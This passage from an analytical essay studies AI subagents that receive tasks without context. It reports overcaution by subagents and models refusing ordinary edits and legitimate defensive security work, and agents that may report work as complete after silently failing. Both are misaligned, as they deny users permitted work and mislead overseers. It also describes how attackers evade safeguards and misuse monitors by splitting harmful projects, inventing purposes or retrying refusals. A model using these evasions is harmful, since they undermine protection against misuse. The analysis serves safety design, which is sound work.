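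Neither default can remove both the incentive to strip a task's purpose and the incentive to invent one. Suppose a subagent accepts a harmful task with probability *b* if the sender admits the bad purpose, *s* if the sender gives no purpose, and *g* if the sender gives a good purpose that the subagent can't check. The sender gains by stripping the purpose if *s* is greater than *b*, and by inventing one if *g* is greater than *b*. Removing both incentives would require *b* to be at least as large as *s* and *g*. A sender who admitted to planning harm would then do at least as well as one who said nothing or lied, so reading the purpose would give the subagent no protection.

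Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subagent carries out an attacker's task 10% of the time when told its real purpose and 80% of the time when told a harmless false one. If the subagent fails open, it accepts every task with no stated purpose, so an attacker who deletes the purpose succeeds ten times as often. If it fails closed, it refuses all such tasks, but the attacker can still lie and succeed 80% of the time. Making the subagent better at recognising bad purposes lowers the 10% figure, which only gives attackers more reason to hide them. Lowering the 80% figure does help, and the subagent can do that by giving little weight to a reassuring statement unless a record supports it. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers similarly say that software shouldn't skip a confirmation because an untrusted tool is labelled read-only. Trusting a label that says a tool is destructive is much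 less risky, since it usually just leads to an extra warning.

### Failing open on context alone

The 100% in that example is for a subagent that checks only the purpose. In practice, a subagent's decision can also depend on whether the content is dangerous regardless of who wants it, whether the harness permits the action, whether the action is reversible, and whether the context is acceptable. Failing open on context lets a task through only the last of these tests, and the others still apply.

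XS-Leaks' *Fetch Metadata* recommends Fetch Metadata headers as one layer of defence and warns against using them to replace others, such as restrictions on when browsers send login cookies. In Amazon's rules, "IfExists" makes a condition count as met when its key is missing, but the other conditions in the rule can still fail. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers advise developers to rely for guarantees on controls such as sandboxes and network limits, which work whether or not a label is accurate.

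A subagent that fails open on Call D can still refuse to help make a weapon, because that refusal doesn't depend on who is asking. On Call C, the harness can hold the files for 30 days before erasing them, and no prompt can change that if the orchestrator has no access to the setting. Both protections still work when an attacker removes information from the task, because neither relies on that information.

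Call B, the check for a known flaw, has far fewer other safeguards. A network limit could confine the subagent to the company's own machines, which would settle most cases because the list of machines would substitute for the missing permission. Without such a limit, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the owner agreed, and if the subagent fails open when that context is missing, little else will stop an intruder.

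## The measured costs of complying and refusing without context

Without context, a subagent may help with part of a harmful project if it proceeds, or leave legitimate work undone if it stops. Researchers have measured both problems, though mostly with requests sent directly to a single model. There is less evidence on subagents, and it comes from one benchmark and a few user reports.

### Harm that a single request doesn't reveal

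Attackers have already hidden a project's purpose by dividing the work into parts, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Models refuse much less often when a question is divided into parts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote hard questions about biology and cybersecurity and kept only those that safety-trained models refused. When asked the biology questions directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of them and GPT-5 about 1%. When the researchers divided the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42% of the parts and GPT-5 answered 48%.

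The gap exists partly because the researchers selected questions that Claude models had refused. Answering the parts wasn't always a mistake, because a student could have good reasons to ask many of them. But a subagent with missing context is in much the same position as these models, which refused far less when they couldn't see the whole question.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether detectors do better with more history. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it read one request at a time and 0.86 when it read up to 30 of the same user's most suspicious requests. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit of extra history depends on how well the detector can interpret it.

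*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares several monitors, which are separate models that read an agent's conversation and flag harm. It uses about 6,200 conversations of two main kinds. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others, somebody had planted an instruction in material the agent read, such as an email. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 as the monitor. The middle columns use settings that wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

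| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, divided requests | Harmful conversations flagged, divided requests | Flagged at the right time, divided requests | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation, for what the agent is doing now | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
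| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

The monitor caught 78% of divided projects, and 96% when it read the whole conversation. But the monitor that judged overall intent performed close to chance on planted instructions. In the harmless conversations, the agent had declined to follow the same planted text, but this monitor reacted to the text either way.

A flag counts as timely in the table if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the goal. Most untimely flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A subagent that stopped whenever a task looked like preparation for something bad would probably make the same mistake.

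The quotations did almost as well as the whole conversation, and better on timing. A harness that keeps prompts short could therefore pass a few relevant sentences, instead of the full history, to whatever checks a subagent's work.

Harmful conversations are much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark. If 100 conversations in 100,000 were harmful, the monitor that judged overall intent would catch about 96 and could flag up to 9,990 harmless ones. More context improves the ranking of cases, but about 99 in 100 flags at that setting would still be wrong.

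Single messages were fairly informative in this benchmark, which seems to conflict with the claim in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) that one request is "almost information-free in isolation", but the two works studied different things. *Inference-Layer Security* covers patterns such as request timing and accumulating refusals, which no single request can show. Pramod and colleagues' monitor read messages from an agent that had seen the whole conversation, so even one message could reveal something about earlier requests. A subagent's task reveals only what the orchestrator put into it. The benchmark figures may therefore be optimistic for subagents, particularly since a single model wrote all the agent's messages in the divided conversations. Pramod and colleagues also say that good results don't show that a monitor would withstand someone trying to evade it.

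Even the orchestrator may have too little information. *Magnet* (2026) finds that detectors limited to one session fail when a harmful goal is spread over several. It recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, separately from what the user appears to intend. The company running the service would have to keep that record, since copying the orchestrator's whole conversation to the subagent wouldn't supply it.

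Longer histories may also be harder to read. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) found that language models and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, both detected misuse less well as the preceding text grew. Only 29 sessions reached 128,000 tokens, and longer sessions differed in content from shorter ones, so length may not be the cause. Still, the result gives developers no reason to assume that sending the full history is safest.

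### The same model alone and as a subagent

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on its own and as a subagent. Each of their 300 computer tasks starts with a harmless user instruction, and the danger appears only during the work. For example, a web page may turn out to be a phishing site, or a document the agent is supposed to forward may contain confidential login details. A task counted as harmful if at least one of three runs ended in harm.

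Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when GPT-5, as the orchestrator, sent it the tasks in parts. The rate was about 91% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet filled both roles, so using GPT-5 as the orchestrator explains little of the increase.

Ding and colleagues attribute the increase to splitting the task, which hid the signs of harm from the model. Even when they gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet all the subtasks together, it couldn't work out what the user had originally wanted. Another finding supports this explanation. Models working alone mostly refused in the first few steps and rarely reconsidered later. Because a subagent starts afresh with each subtask, it has several sets of first steps in which to refuse. This should have produced more refusals, yet harm became more common.

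The single agent could take at most 15 steps, while the orchestrator could assign up to five subtasks of five steps each, so some of the extra harm may have come from having more steps to finish the task. Open-source models working alone already caused harm in more than 90% of tasks, so delegation could not have raised their rate much.

A stated purpose might have helped only indirectly. The users' instructions were innocent, so repeating them to the subagent wouldn't have revealed the danger. But a subagent that knows the user wants to pay an electricity bill has some chance of noticing that the page doesn't belong to the electricity company, and a much better chance than one told only to "type the card number into the box".

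### Security requests that models refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the downsides of refusing. It draws on 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the exercise and every request came from a defender, so almost any refusal was an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a legitimate request that was safe to fulfil.

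The models refused 12.2% of the requests, or 291 in all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task:

| Task | What it involves | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Making a system's settings more secure | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | Examining malicious software | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | Looking for security weaknesses | 22.7% |
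| Incident response | Investigating and repairing a break-in | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | Reading records of a system's activity | 0% |

Call B, which checks a named server for a known flaw, is a vulnerability assessment. These students could rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may instead fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting that the work is complete.

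Requests that included at least one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests that students made for different reasons, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks rather than the terms.

The terms alone don't explain the refusals, however. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse. A program that used only the security terms and statements of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request reached 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in overall meaning, and an orchestrator would find that resemblance harder to avoid than a list of forbidden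 words.

### Why stating authorisation didn't help

The model refused more often when told that the work was authorised. It refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. It refused 50.0% of requests that contained both a security term and a sign of authorisation, compared with 28.7% of those with a security term alone.

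Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people who want to misuse it often claim to have permission. If either is right, an orchestrator that adds "the user is authorised to do this" to a subagent's task to prevent a refusal may make one more likely.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The published rates imply that only about 140 requests contained a sign of authorisation and only about 10 of these also contained a security term, so the 50.0% is probably five refusals in 10 requests. People may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they expected a refusal, in which case those requests sounded riskier and would have been refused more often anyway.

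To test for this, the researchers had a model rewrite refused requests to remove the authorisation while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some refused requests will succeed on a second attempt by chance. The researchers don't report repeating the requests unchanged, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from the rewriting.

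The labels have problems too. A request counted as containing authorisation if it included any of a set of phrases, but some of these, such as "our network" and "competition", don't claim permission. Refusals were identified with another set of phrases. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, compared with 50% by the phrase search. That sample must have contained an unusually large share of refusals, since the rate in the full data was 12.2%, but the difference suggests that the published rates are too high. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

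Authorisation is also distinct from purpose. In the paper's example of a rewritten request, a student originally asked for a tool to test default passwords for a competition try-out, "to train our cyber athletes". The rewrite changed this to a cybersecurity challenge to improve the team's skills, and the model helped. Because the rewrite still gave some purpose, the result is little evidence of whether removing the purpose would have helped or hurt.

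Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports that models were somewhat more willing to assist when defenders described damage that was already happening, though the benefit vanished once security terms or claims of authorisation appeared. A description of a break-in gives a reason for the work, which a claim of authorisation does not. For Call B, an orchestrator might do better to write "The shop's website went down this morning, and we need to know whether this flaw was the cause" than "I am authorised to test this server." The difference Campbell found was small, so this approach is reasonable to try but is not an established remedy.

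These results don't support the idea that stating a purpose in the prompt will fix over-refusal. Campbell recommends making authorisation a signal from the system instead of text that anyone can type. In an agent harness, this signal could be a field that the orchestrator can't edit. Moving the claim of authorisation into a subagent's standing instructions may not be enough. Campbell and colleagues expect that a line such as "you are a security agent authorized to analyze threats" could also increase refusals, though they didn't test it.

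### How context changes safety judgments

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that context strongly affects whether people think a model should answer a request, with a probability below 1 in 10,000 that chance alone would produce the effect. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe context for each of 450 harmful-looking questions, making 900 items. About 21 people judged each item, and the majority view became the correct answer.

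The seven models on the Stanford page agreed with the majority on between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of items. A model that ignored the context would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so it would disagree with the majority on one of them whenever people's verdicts differed. These models were therefore probably using the context to some extent. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe contexts, particularly among commercial models, which suggests that people often accepted a good explanation when the model didn't.

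*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether a request was safe. One test used 194 requests with slang or references to events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Explanations that belonged to other requests made little difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more text.

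In another test, the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", using policies that, for instance, permitted sexual content or forbade even neutral information about violence. The judges mostly continued to apply the standards from their training. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a model uses new information when its existing leaning is weak and largely ignores it otherwise.

This would fit the students' experience, since a model that firmly views requests about exploits as dangerous may barely respond to a sentence about who is asking. If subagents behave like these judges, a stated purpose should help most with ambiguous tasks, where the model has no firm view. The comparison is indirect because the judges classified other people's requests, and the added information explained words rather than the reason for the work.

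Context can also make an answer look less safe. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026), raters scored AI advice for people in vulnerable circumstances. Those who didn't know the person's circumstances rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety, while those who did rated the same answers 3 out of 7. A subagent that writes general advice on dieting without knowing that the reader has an eating disorder could also judge its advice safer than it is. Refusing every such question would be a poor solution, since most readers would lose useful advice.

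### Subagents that refused ordinary work

A 2026 bug report on Claude Code (issue 49363) describes five subagents working in parallel, three of which refused to make ordinary edits. The harness had added an ambiguously worded reminder about malware to the files they read, and those three took it to forbid changes to the code, even though the code was harmless.

*Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the issue, begins with a similar account from a user of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agents. The reminder told Claude to check each file for malware. Claude found none, but still concluded that it must not write any code, and stopped. Anthropic charged for each of these sessions.

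The title calls the fault a regression, meaning it returned after a fix, and the user believed that Anthropic had dealt with it earlier only because of another Hacker News discussion. The issue was about version 2.1.111 of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates version 2.1.113 to April 17, 2026. The next day's release listed only one fix, for a crash in a permission dialog, so it didn't address the reminder.

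One report can show that this failure is possible and that subagents in the same job can react differently to the same warning, but not how common the failure is. Even in a random sample, three refusals in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. This sample is also biased toward failures, because people rarely file a bug report when everything works.

The report also can't show that missing context caused the refusals, because the warning triggered them. Missing context may have contributed by leaving the subagents with less evidence that the work was legitimate. An experiment could separate the two causes by running the same edits with and without the warning, and with and without a sentence explaining their purpose.

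One comment in the discussion is weak evidence that context would have helped. A user told Claude the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files. That user was talking to Claude directly, but a subagent often has nobody to correct it. Another commenter suggested running the malware check first and removing it from the conversation before continuing. This would keep the check without letting its wording affect later work, and nobody would have to supply a purpose.

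A user of Google's Antigravity, another programming agent, reported a refusal closer to Call B in *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*. The user had asked the orchestrator to start a subagent that would look for bugs and security issues in the user's own website code. The subagent stopped at once and replied that its safety guidelines prohibited looking for vulnerabilities in "concrete targets". The user had told the orchestrator whose code it was, but the report doesn't include the orchestrator's message to the subagent, so it's unclear whether the subagent knew this when it refused. To diagnose such refusals, developers would need to keep the exact text each subagent received.

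### How refusals compound

A refusal rate that seems tolerable for one subagent can be serious for a job that needs many. Suppose a job finishes only if all 20 of its subagents comply, and each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the job finishes is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table gives the share of jobs that finish for other numbers of subagents and refusal rates.

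| Wrongful refusals per subagent | 5 subagents | 20 subagents | 100 subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

For 90% of the 20-subagent jobs to finish, each subagent could wrongly refuse only about 0.5% of the time. If subagents refused vulnerability assessments 22.7% of the time, as the older models in the students' competition did, a job that needed only five subagents would finish about 28% of the time.

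The calculation assumes that every part is essential. If a job can continue without some of the results, it may look finished when parts are missing, as in the earlier example, where nobody checked 12 supplier contracts.

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, because subagents in the same job often share a cause of refusal, such as a warning from the harness or a word in a template. In the extreme case, all 20 refuse together in 5% of jobs and none refuse in the rest. 95% of jobs would then finish, compared with 36% under independence, even though each subagent still refuses 5% of the time. A developer therefore needs to record which refusals happened together as well as how many there were.

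A shared cause also makes retrying a refused task less likely to help. If every refused task went to a new subagent that decided independently of the first, the chance of both wrongly refusing would be 0.25%, and about 95% of the 20-subagent jobs would finish. But if the task's wording caused the first refusal, the second subagent will probably refuse too.

Retries weaken correct refusals in the same way. Suppose a version of Call D asks for something that would help make a weapon, and a subagent correctly refuses it 90% of the time. If the harness tries up to five subagents, stopping when one agrees, and their decisions are independent, the chance that one complies is about 41%. A harness that automatically retries every refusal would complete many honest jobs that were refused at first, but it would also answer far more of the requests that its subagents were right to refuse.

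## Defaults that depend on how much harm a task could do

Retrying a refused task or complying without context is sensible for Call A, the date reformatting, but dangerous for Call D, the laboratory question about a pathogen. A hazard-tiered default requires more context as the possible harm grows. To set one, a developer has to decide how likely harm must be before a subagent should stop.

### The threshold rule

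Let *p* be the probability that a call is harmful, *B* the benefit of doing the task if it is legitimate, and *H* the harm that a refusal would prevent if it isn't, with *B* and *H* in the same units. A refusal brings neither the benefit nor the harm, so its value is zero. Complying brings the benefit with probability 1 − *p* and the harm with probability *p*, so its average value is:

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

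Complying is better than refusing when this is above zero, which gives the rule:

Comply when *p* is below *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the subagent should comply unless the task is more likely harmful than not. If the possible harm is 99 times the possible benefit, it should stop once the chance that the task is harmful reaches 1%.

The earlier calculation on missing context gave a probability of harm for a call without context of 0.11% where context is rare and 4.8% where it is routine. The table applies the rule to both probabilities, with *B* set to 1.

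| Harm a refusal would prevent (*H*) | Threshold | If *p* is 0.11% | If *p* is 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Comply | Comply |
| 100 | 0.99% | Comply | Decline |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% | Decline | Decline |

Missing context changes the subagent's decision only in the middle row. In the bottom row, the starting probability of 0.1% was already just above the threshold, so the subagent should decline even if it infers nothing from the missing context.

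*H* covers only the harm that a refusal would prevent. A refusal prevents very little if the requester could get the same answer from a search engine. It also prevents less if the harness will pass the task to another subagent that is likely to agree. If refusing would do damage, such as leaving a security flaw open, avoiding that damage is part of *B*.

### How much the answer depends on the numbers

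With these two probabilities, the inference changes the decision whenever *H* is between about 20 and 900. The table's value of 1,000 is just above that range, and an *H* of 890 would have put "comply" in the 0.11% column.

The top of this range is 45 times the bottom because the likelihood ratios behind the two probabilities, 50 and 1.11, differ by a factor of 45. Changing the starting probability moves the range but leaves that factor the same:

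| Probability of harm before considering context | Values of *H* for which the inference matters |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 200 to 9,000 |
| 0.1% | About 20 to 900 |
| 1% | About 2 to 90 |

At a starting probability of 0.01%, the subagent should comply at an *H* of 100 whatever it infers, but at an *H* of 1,000, whether it should comply depends on what it infers. A more valuable task has a similar effect, since raising *B* from 1 to 10 multiplies every figure in the right-hand column by ten.

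With a starting probability of one in a million, the inference would matter for Call A only if a column of dates could do at least 20,000 times as much harm as good. The developer can therefore let Call A through without studying what missing context means in that harness.

Nobody can estimate the harm from a pathogen question to within a factor of ten, so the rule works better for sorting tasks into a few broad tiers than for calculating an answer for each call. A developer may also decide that no ordinary benefit could outweigh any chance of mass death. This treats *H* as unlimited, so the threshold is zero and no context would be enough to justify helping. OpenAI's ban on helping to create biological weapons works this way.

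### Sorting tasks into tiers

*H* depends largely on severity, reversibility and uplift. Severity is how bad the worst realistic outcome would be. Reversibility matters because harm that somebody can undo is usually only as bad as the effort of undoing it. Uplift is how much the model adds to what the requester could already do.

Anthropic makes uplift central to its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. One hypothetical example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. A developer who sorts tasks by uplift would therefore have to revise the tiers as other tools improve.

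The table places the four calls by these three measures.

| Worst realistic harm | Can anyone undo it? | What the subagent adds | Response without context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Usually | Any amount | Full help | Call A, reformatting dates |
| Serious for a person or organisation | Yes, if the subagent works in reversible steps | The action itself | Reversible steps only | Call C, deleting old files |
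| Serious for a person or organisation | Often not | Little beyond ordinary tools | Limited help | Call B, checking a server for a known flaw |
| Many deaths, or damage on that scale | No | A great deal | Refusal | Call D, if the answer would help someone make a weapon |

For Call C, the subagent can move the files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The worst likely result is that a program can't find a file until somebody moves it back. Uplift matters little here, because the harm comes from the deletion and not from anything the requester learns.

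The subagent can do Call B in two ways. It can read the software version that many servers send to every visitor and compare it with the published list of affected versions, or it can try to exploit the flaw and see whether the attack works. Without context, it should only compare versions, which any free scanner could do, and should not try the exploit until it has a record of the owner's permission. It should also refuse to write a new, working exploit without such a record, because that could seriously harm an organisation and would add a great deal to what most people can do.

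Call D falls into the last tier only if the answer would bring someone closer to a weapon. The subagent gives full help with a question that an ordinary laboratory handbook would answer. For questions in between, it can explain the general biology and leave out the laboratory detail.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity tasks into four groups: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk (such as penetration testing and writing exploits), low-risk (such as scanning publicly accessible systems) and benign (such as debugging and fixing known flaws). Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. This matches the threshold table, in which the inference from missing context matters only for tasks in the middle. Anthropic planned to block the high-risk group for Fable 5 until it could better limit access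 to people it knew to be trustworthy, which is in effect a fail-closed default for that group.

### Safe completions

Limited help is a third option that the threshold rule leaves out. OpenAI began training models to give limited help in August 2025, starting with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. In their example, OpenAI's o3 was asked about the electrical set-up for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. An orchestrator's tasks usually read more like the engineering exercise.

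Safe-completion training scores the reply instead. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, one grader scores each reply for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed but dangerous answer gets 0 because its safety score is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward because it doesn't help. General guidance that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6.

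Multiplying the scores can still favor a reply that commits a slight violation. If that reply is fully helpful and scores 0.9 for safety, it would earn 0.9 and beat the safe reply. The result therefore depends on how severely the grader penalizes small violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four replies to each. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's replies were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also rated GPT-5 safer and more helpful on prompts about illegal activity.

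GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. A more controlled test compared two models that OpenAI trained identically except for the safety method. Safe-completion training again improved safety on dual-use prompts. On the biology prompts it made no difference to safety, but the safe replies from the model trained this way were about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. So the method may account for only part of GPT-5's advantage.

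The method suits a subagent with missing context because the subagent doesn't have to estimate who is asking. It also reduces what a user can gain by stripping context from a request. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information that it would give to others. Deleting the threat would get that user the general information but not the operational detail. More recent research has continued to work on refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to make the reply more explanatory and constructive while keeping the model's decision to refuse. An orchestrator could pass such a reply on to the user as a useful result.

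Limited help also changes the arithmetic. Suppose it provides half the benefit of full help and a twentieth of the harm. The table shows the best response at each level of harm:

| *H* | If *p* is 0.11% | If *p* is 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full help | Full help |
| 100 | Full help | Limited help |
| 1,000 | Limited help | Refuse |

In the middle row, an overly suspicious subagent now gives a partial answer instead of none. But in the bottom row, the subagent's inference from missing context now affects its decision, which it didn't when the subagent could only comply or refuse. At this *H*, a developer who wants the same response under both readings would have to make limited help even less harmful, for example by restricting it to what textbooks already say.

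### Classifiers that switch models

Anthropic uses its classifiers for a similar purpose. On Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successors, the classifiers can send a request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8. Requests about dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design, go to Claude Opus 5, as does a narrow set of tasks in developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of rerouting them.

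The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a spreadsheet from a virology laboratory might trigger them even on Call A. A refusal would leave the dates unchanged, but the weaker model can reformat them as well as the stronger one.

A developer can therefore reasonably switch models on much weaker evidence than would justify a refusal. If the weaker model keeps 90% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, and *H* is 100, switching is better than full help once the probability of harm passes about 0.12%, while refusing is better than full help only above 0.99%.

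The weaker model, Opus 4.8, also needs safeguards. According to CyberScoop, it could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source projects from a general description when its safeguards were off, and 1% when they were on.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble risky ones, and calls these requests a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also shows why harmless and risky requests are hard to separate, using the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

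Anthropic has published several figures on how often the classifiers interrupt work:

- **At launch**, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes justified blocks, so it limits the total disruption but isn't a false-positive rate.
- **In August 2026**, an update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.
- **In September 2026**, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

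The two later figures are reductions, so they don't show what share of harmless requests still trigger a classifier. If 100 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions triggered one before the update, an 85% cut would leave 15, but the starting number could have been much higher or lower. Part of the 60% reduction also came from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that even after these changes, Fable 5.1's classifiers were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

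Anthropic also offers each of these models to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos, with fewer restrictions, so comparing benchmark scores gives another estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a smaller gap for the next version on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, with 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The tests are different, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the classifiers became more accurate.

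An orchestrator may not notice a switch between models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the change in a separate log entry, not in the answer's text. Developers who call the model through Anthropic's API have to turn switching on themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. A harness that checks only the status code would count the refusal as a completed task, the same problem as the "success: true" label in ZeroClaw.

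### Verified access

Switching models still leaves a security professional with a weaker tool. Anthropic's remedy is to verify the person or organisation once and then relax the classifiers for their account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, introduced in October 2026:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
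| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual applicant must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has been slowing Red Team decisions. No level permits mass destruction of data, extortion or any request with a stated malicious intent. A similar programme covers the life sciences.

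Verification provides the kind of system-level signal that Campbell recommended. An orchestrator can't gain Red Team Access just by claiming to have it. In exchange, the customer gives up some privacy, since participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

### Whether a subagent inherits verified status

Anthropic's rules for the programme don't mention subagents. An administrator turns the programme on for a workspace in Anthropic's developer console or for a role in a company account, and on a Team plan it applies to every user. This suggests that a subagent should get the same relaxed classifiers as the orchestrator if its calls go through the same workspace or user account, even if its prompt mentions no person or reason. That would give the subagent an advantage it lacked in the earlier hospital example, where a statement about verified pharmacists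 never reached it.

The status can be lost if the harness runs the subagent on a different model. The current programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from certain versions onwards, but not Fable. Cursor narrowed the restriction further in June 2026. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), an administrator turned on verified access for one group of people and for specific models, and other models in the same conversation kept their usual settings. If a harness gives the orchestrator an approved model and its subagents a cheaper one that isn't approved, security work could therefore be blocked only after it has been delegated.

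A subagent on an approved model may still refuse a task, because verification changes only the classifiers. Anthropic warns that the model itself can still refuse participants' requests. The subagent judges the task by its text, which may not include the account's status.

A subagent may also inherit more permission than it should. For example, a verified company's orchestrator might read a customer's email and send a subagent to test the server named in it. The call would come from an approved workspace even though a stranger made the request. Anthropic tries to prevent this by limiting the programme to a company's own code and systems unless the company gets separate approval for work on customers' behalf. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. But a subagent that sees only the server's name can't tell whether the company is following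 these rules.

For Call B, verified status therefore shows that the call comes from a vetted organisation, but not that the organisation owns this server. The harness would still need a list of the systems each test covers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5. These signals can change the estimated probability that a call is harmful, but like verification, they describe the account and not the task.

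### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The main objection to tiers is that someone can split a dangerous project into parts that each fall into a harmless tier. Each subagent then applies the rule correctly to what it can see, and together they finish the project. Brown and colleagues found that models answer the parts of questions that they refuse as a whole.

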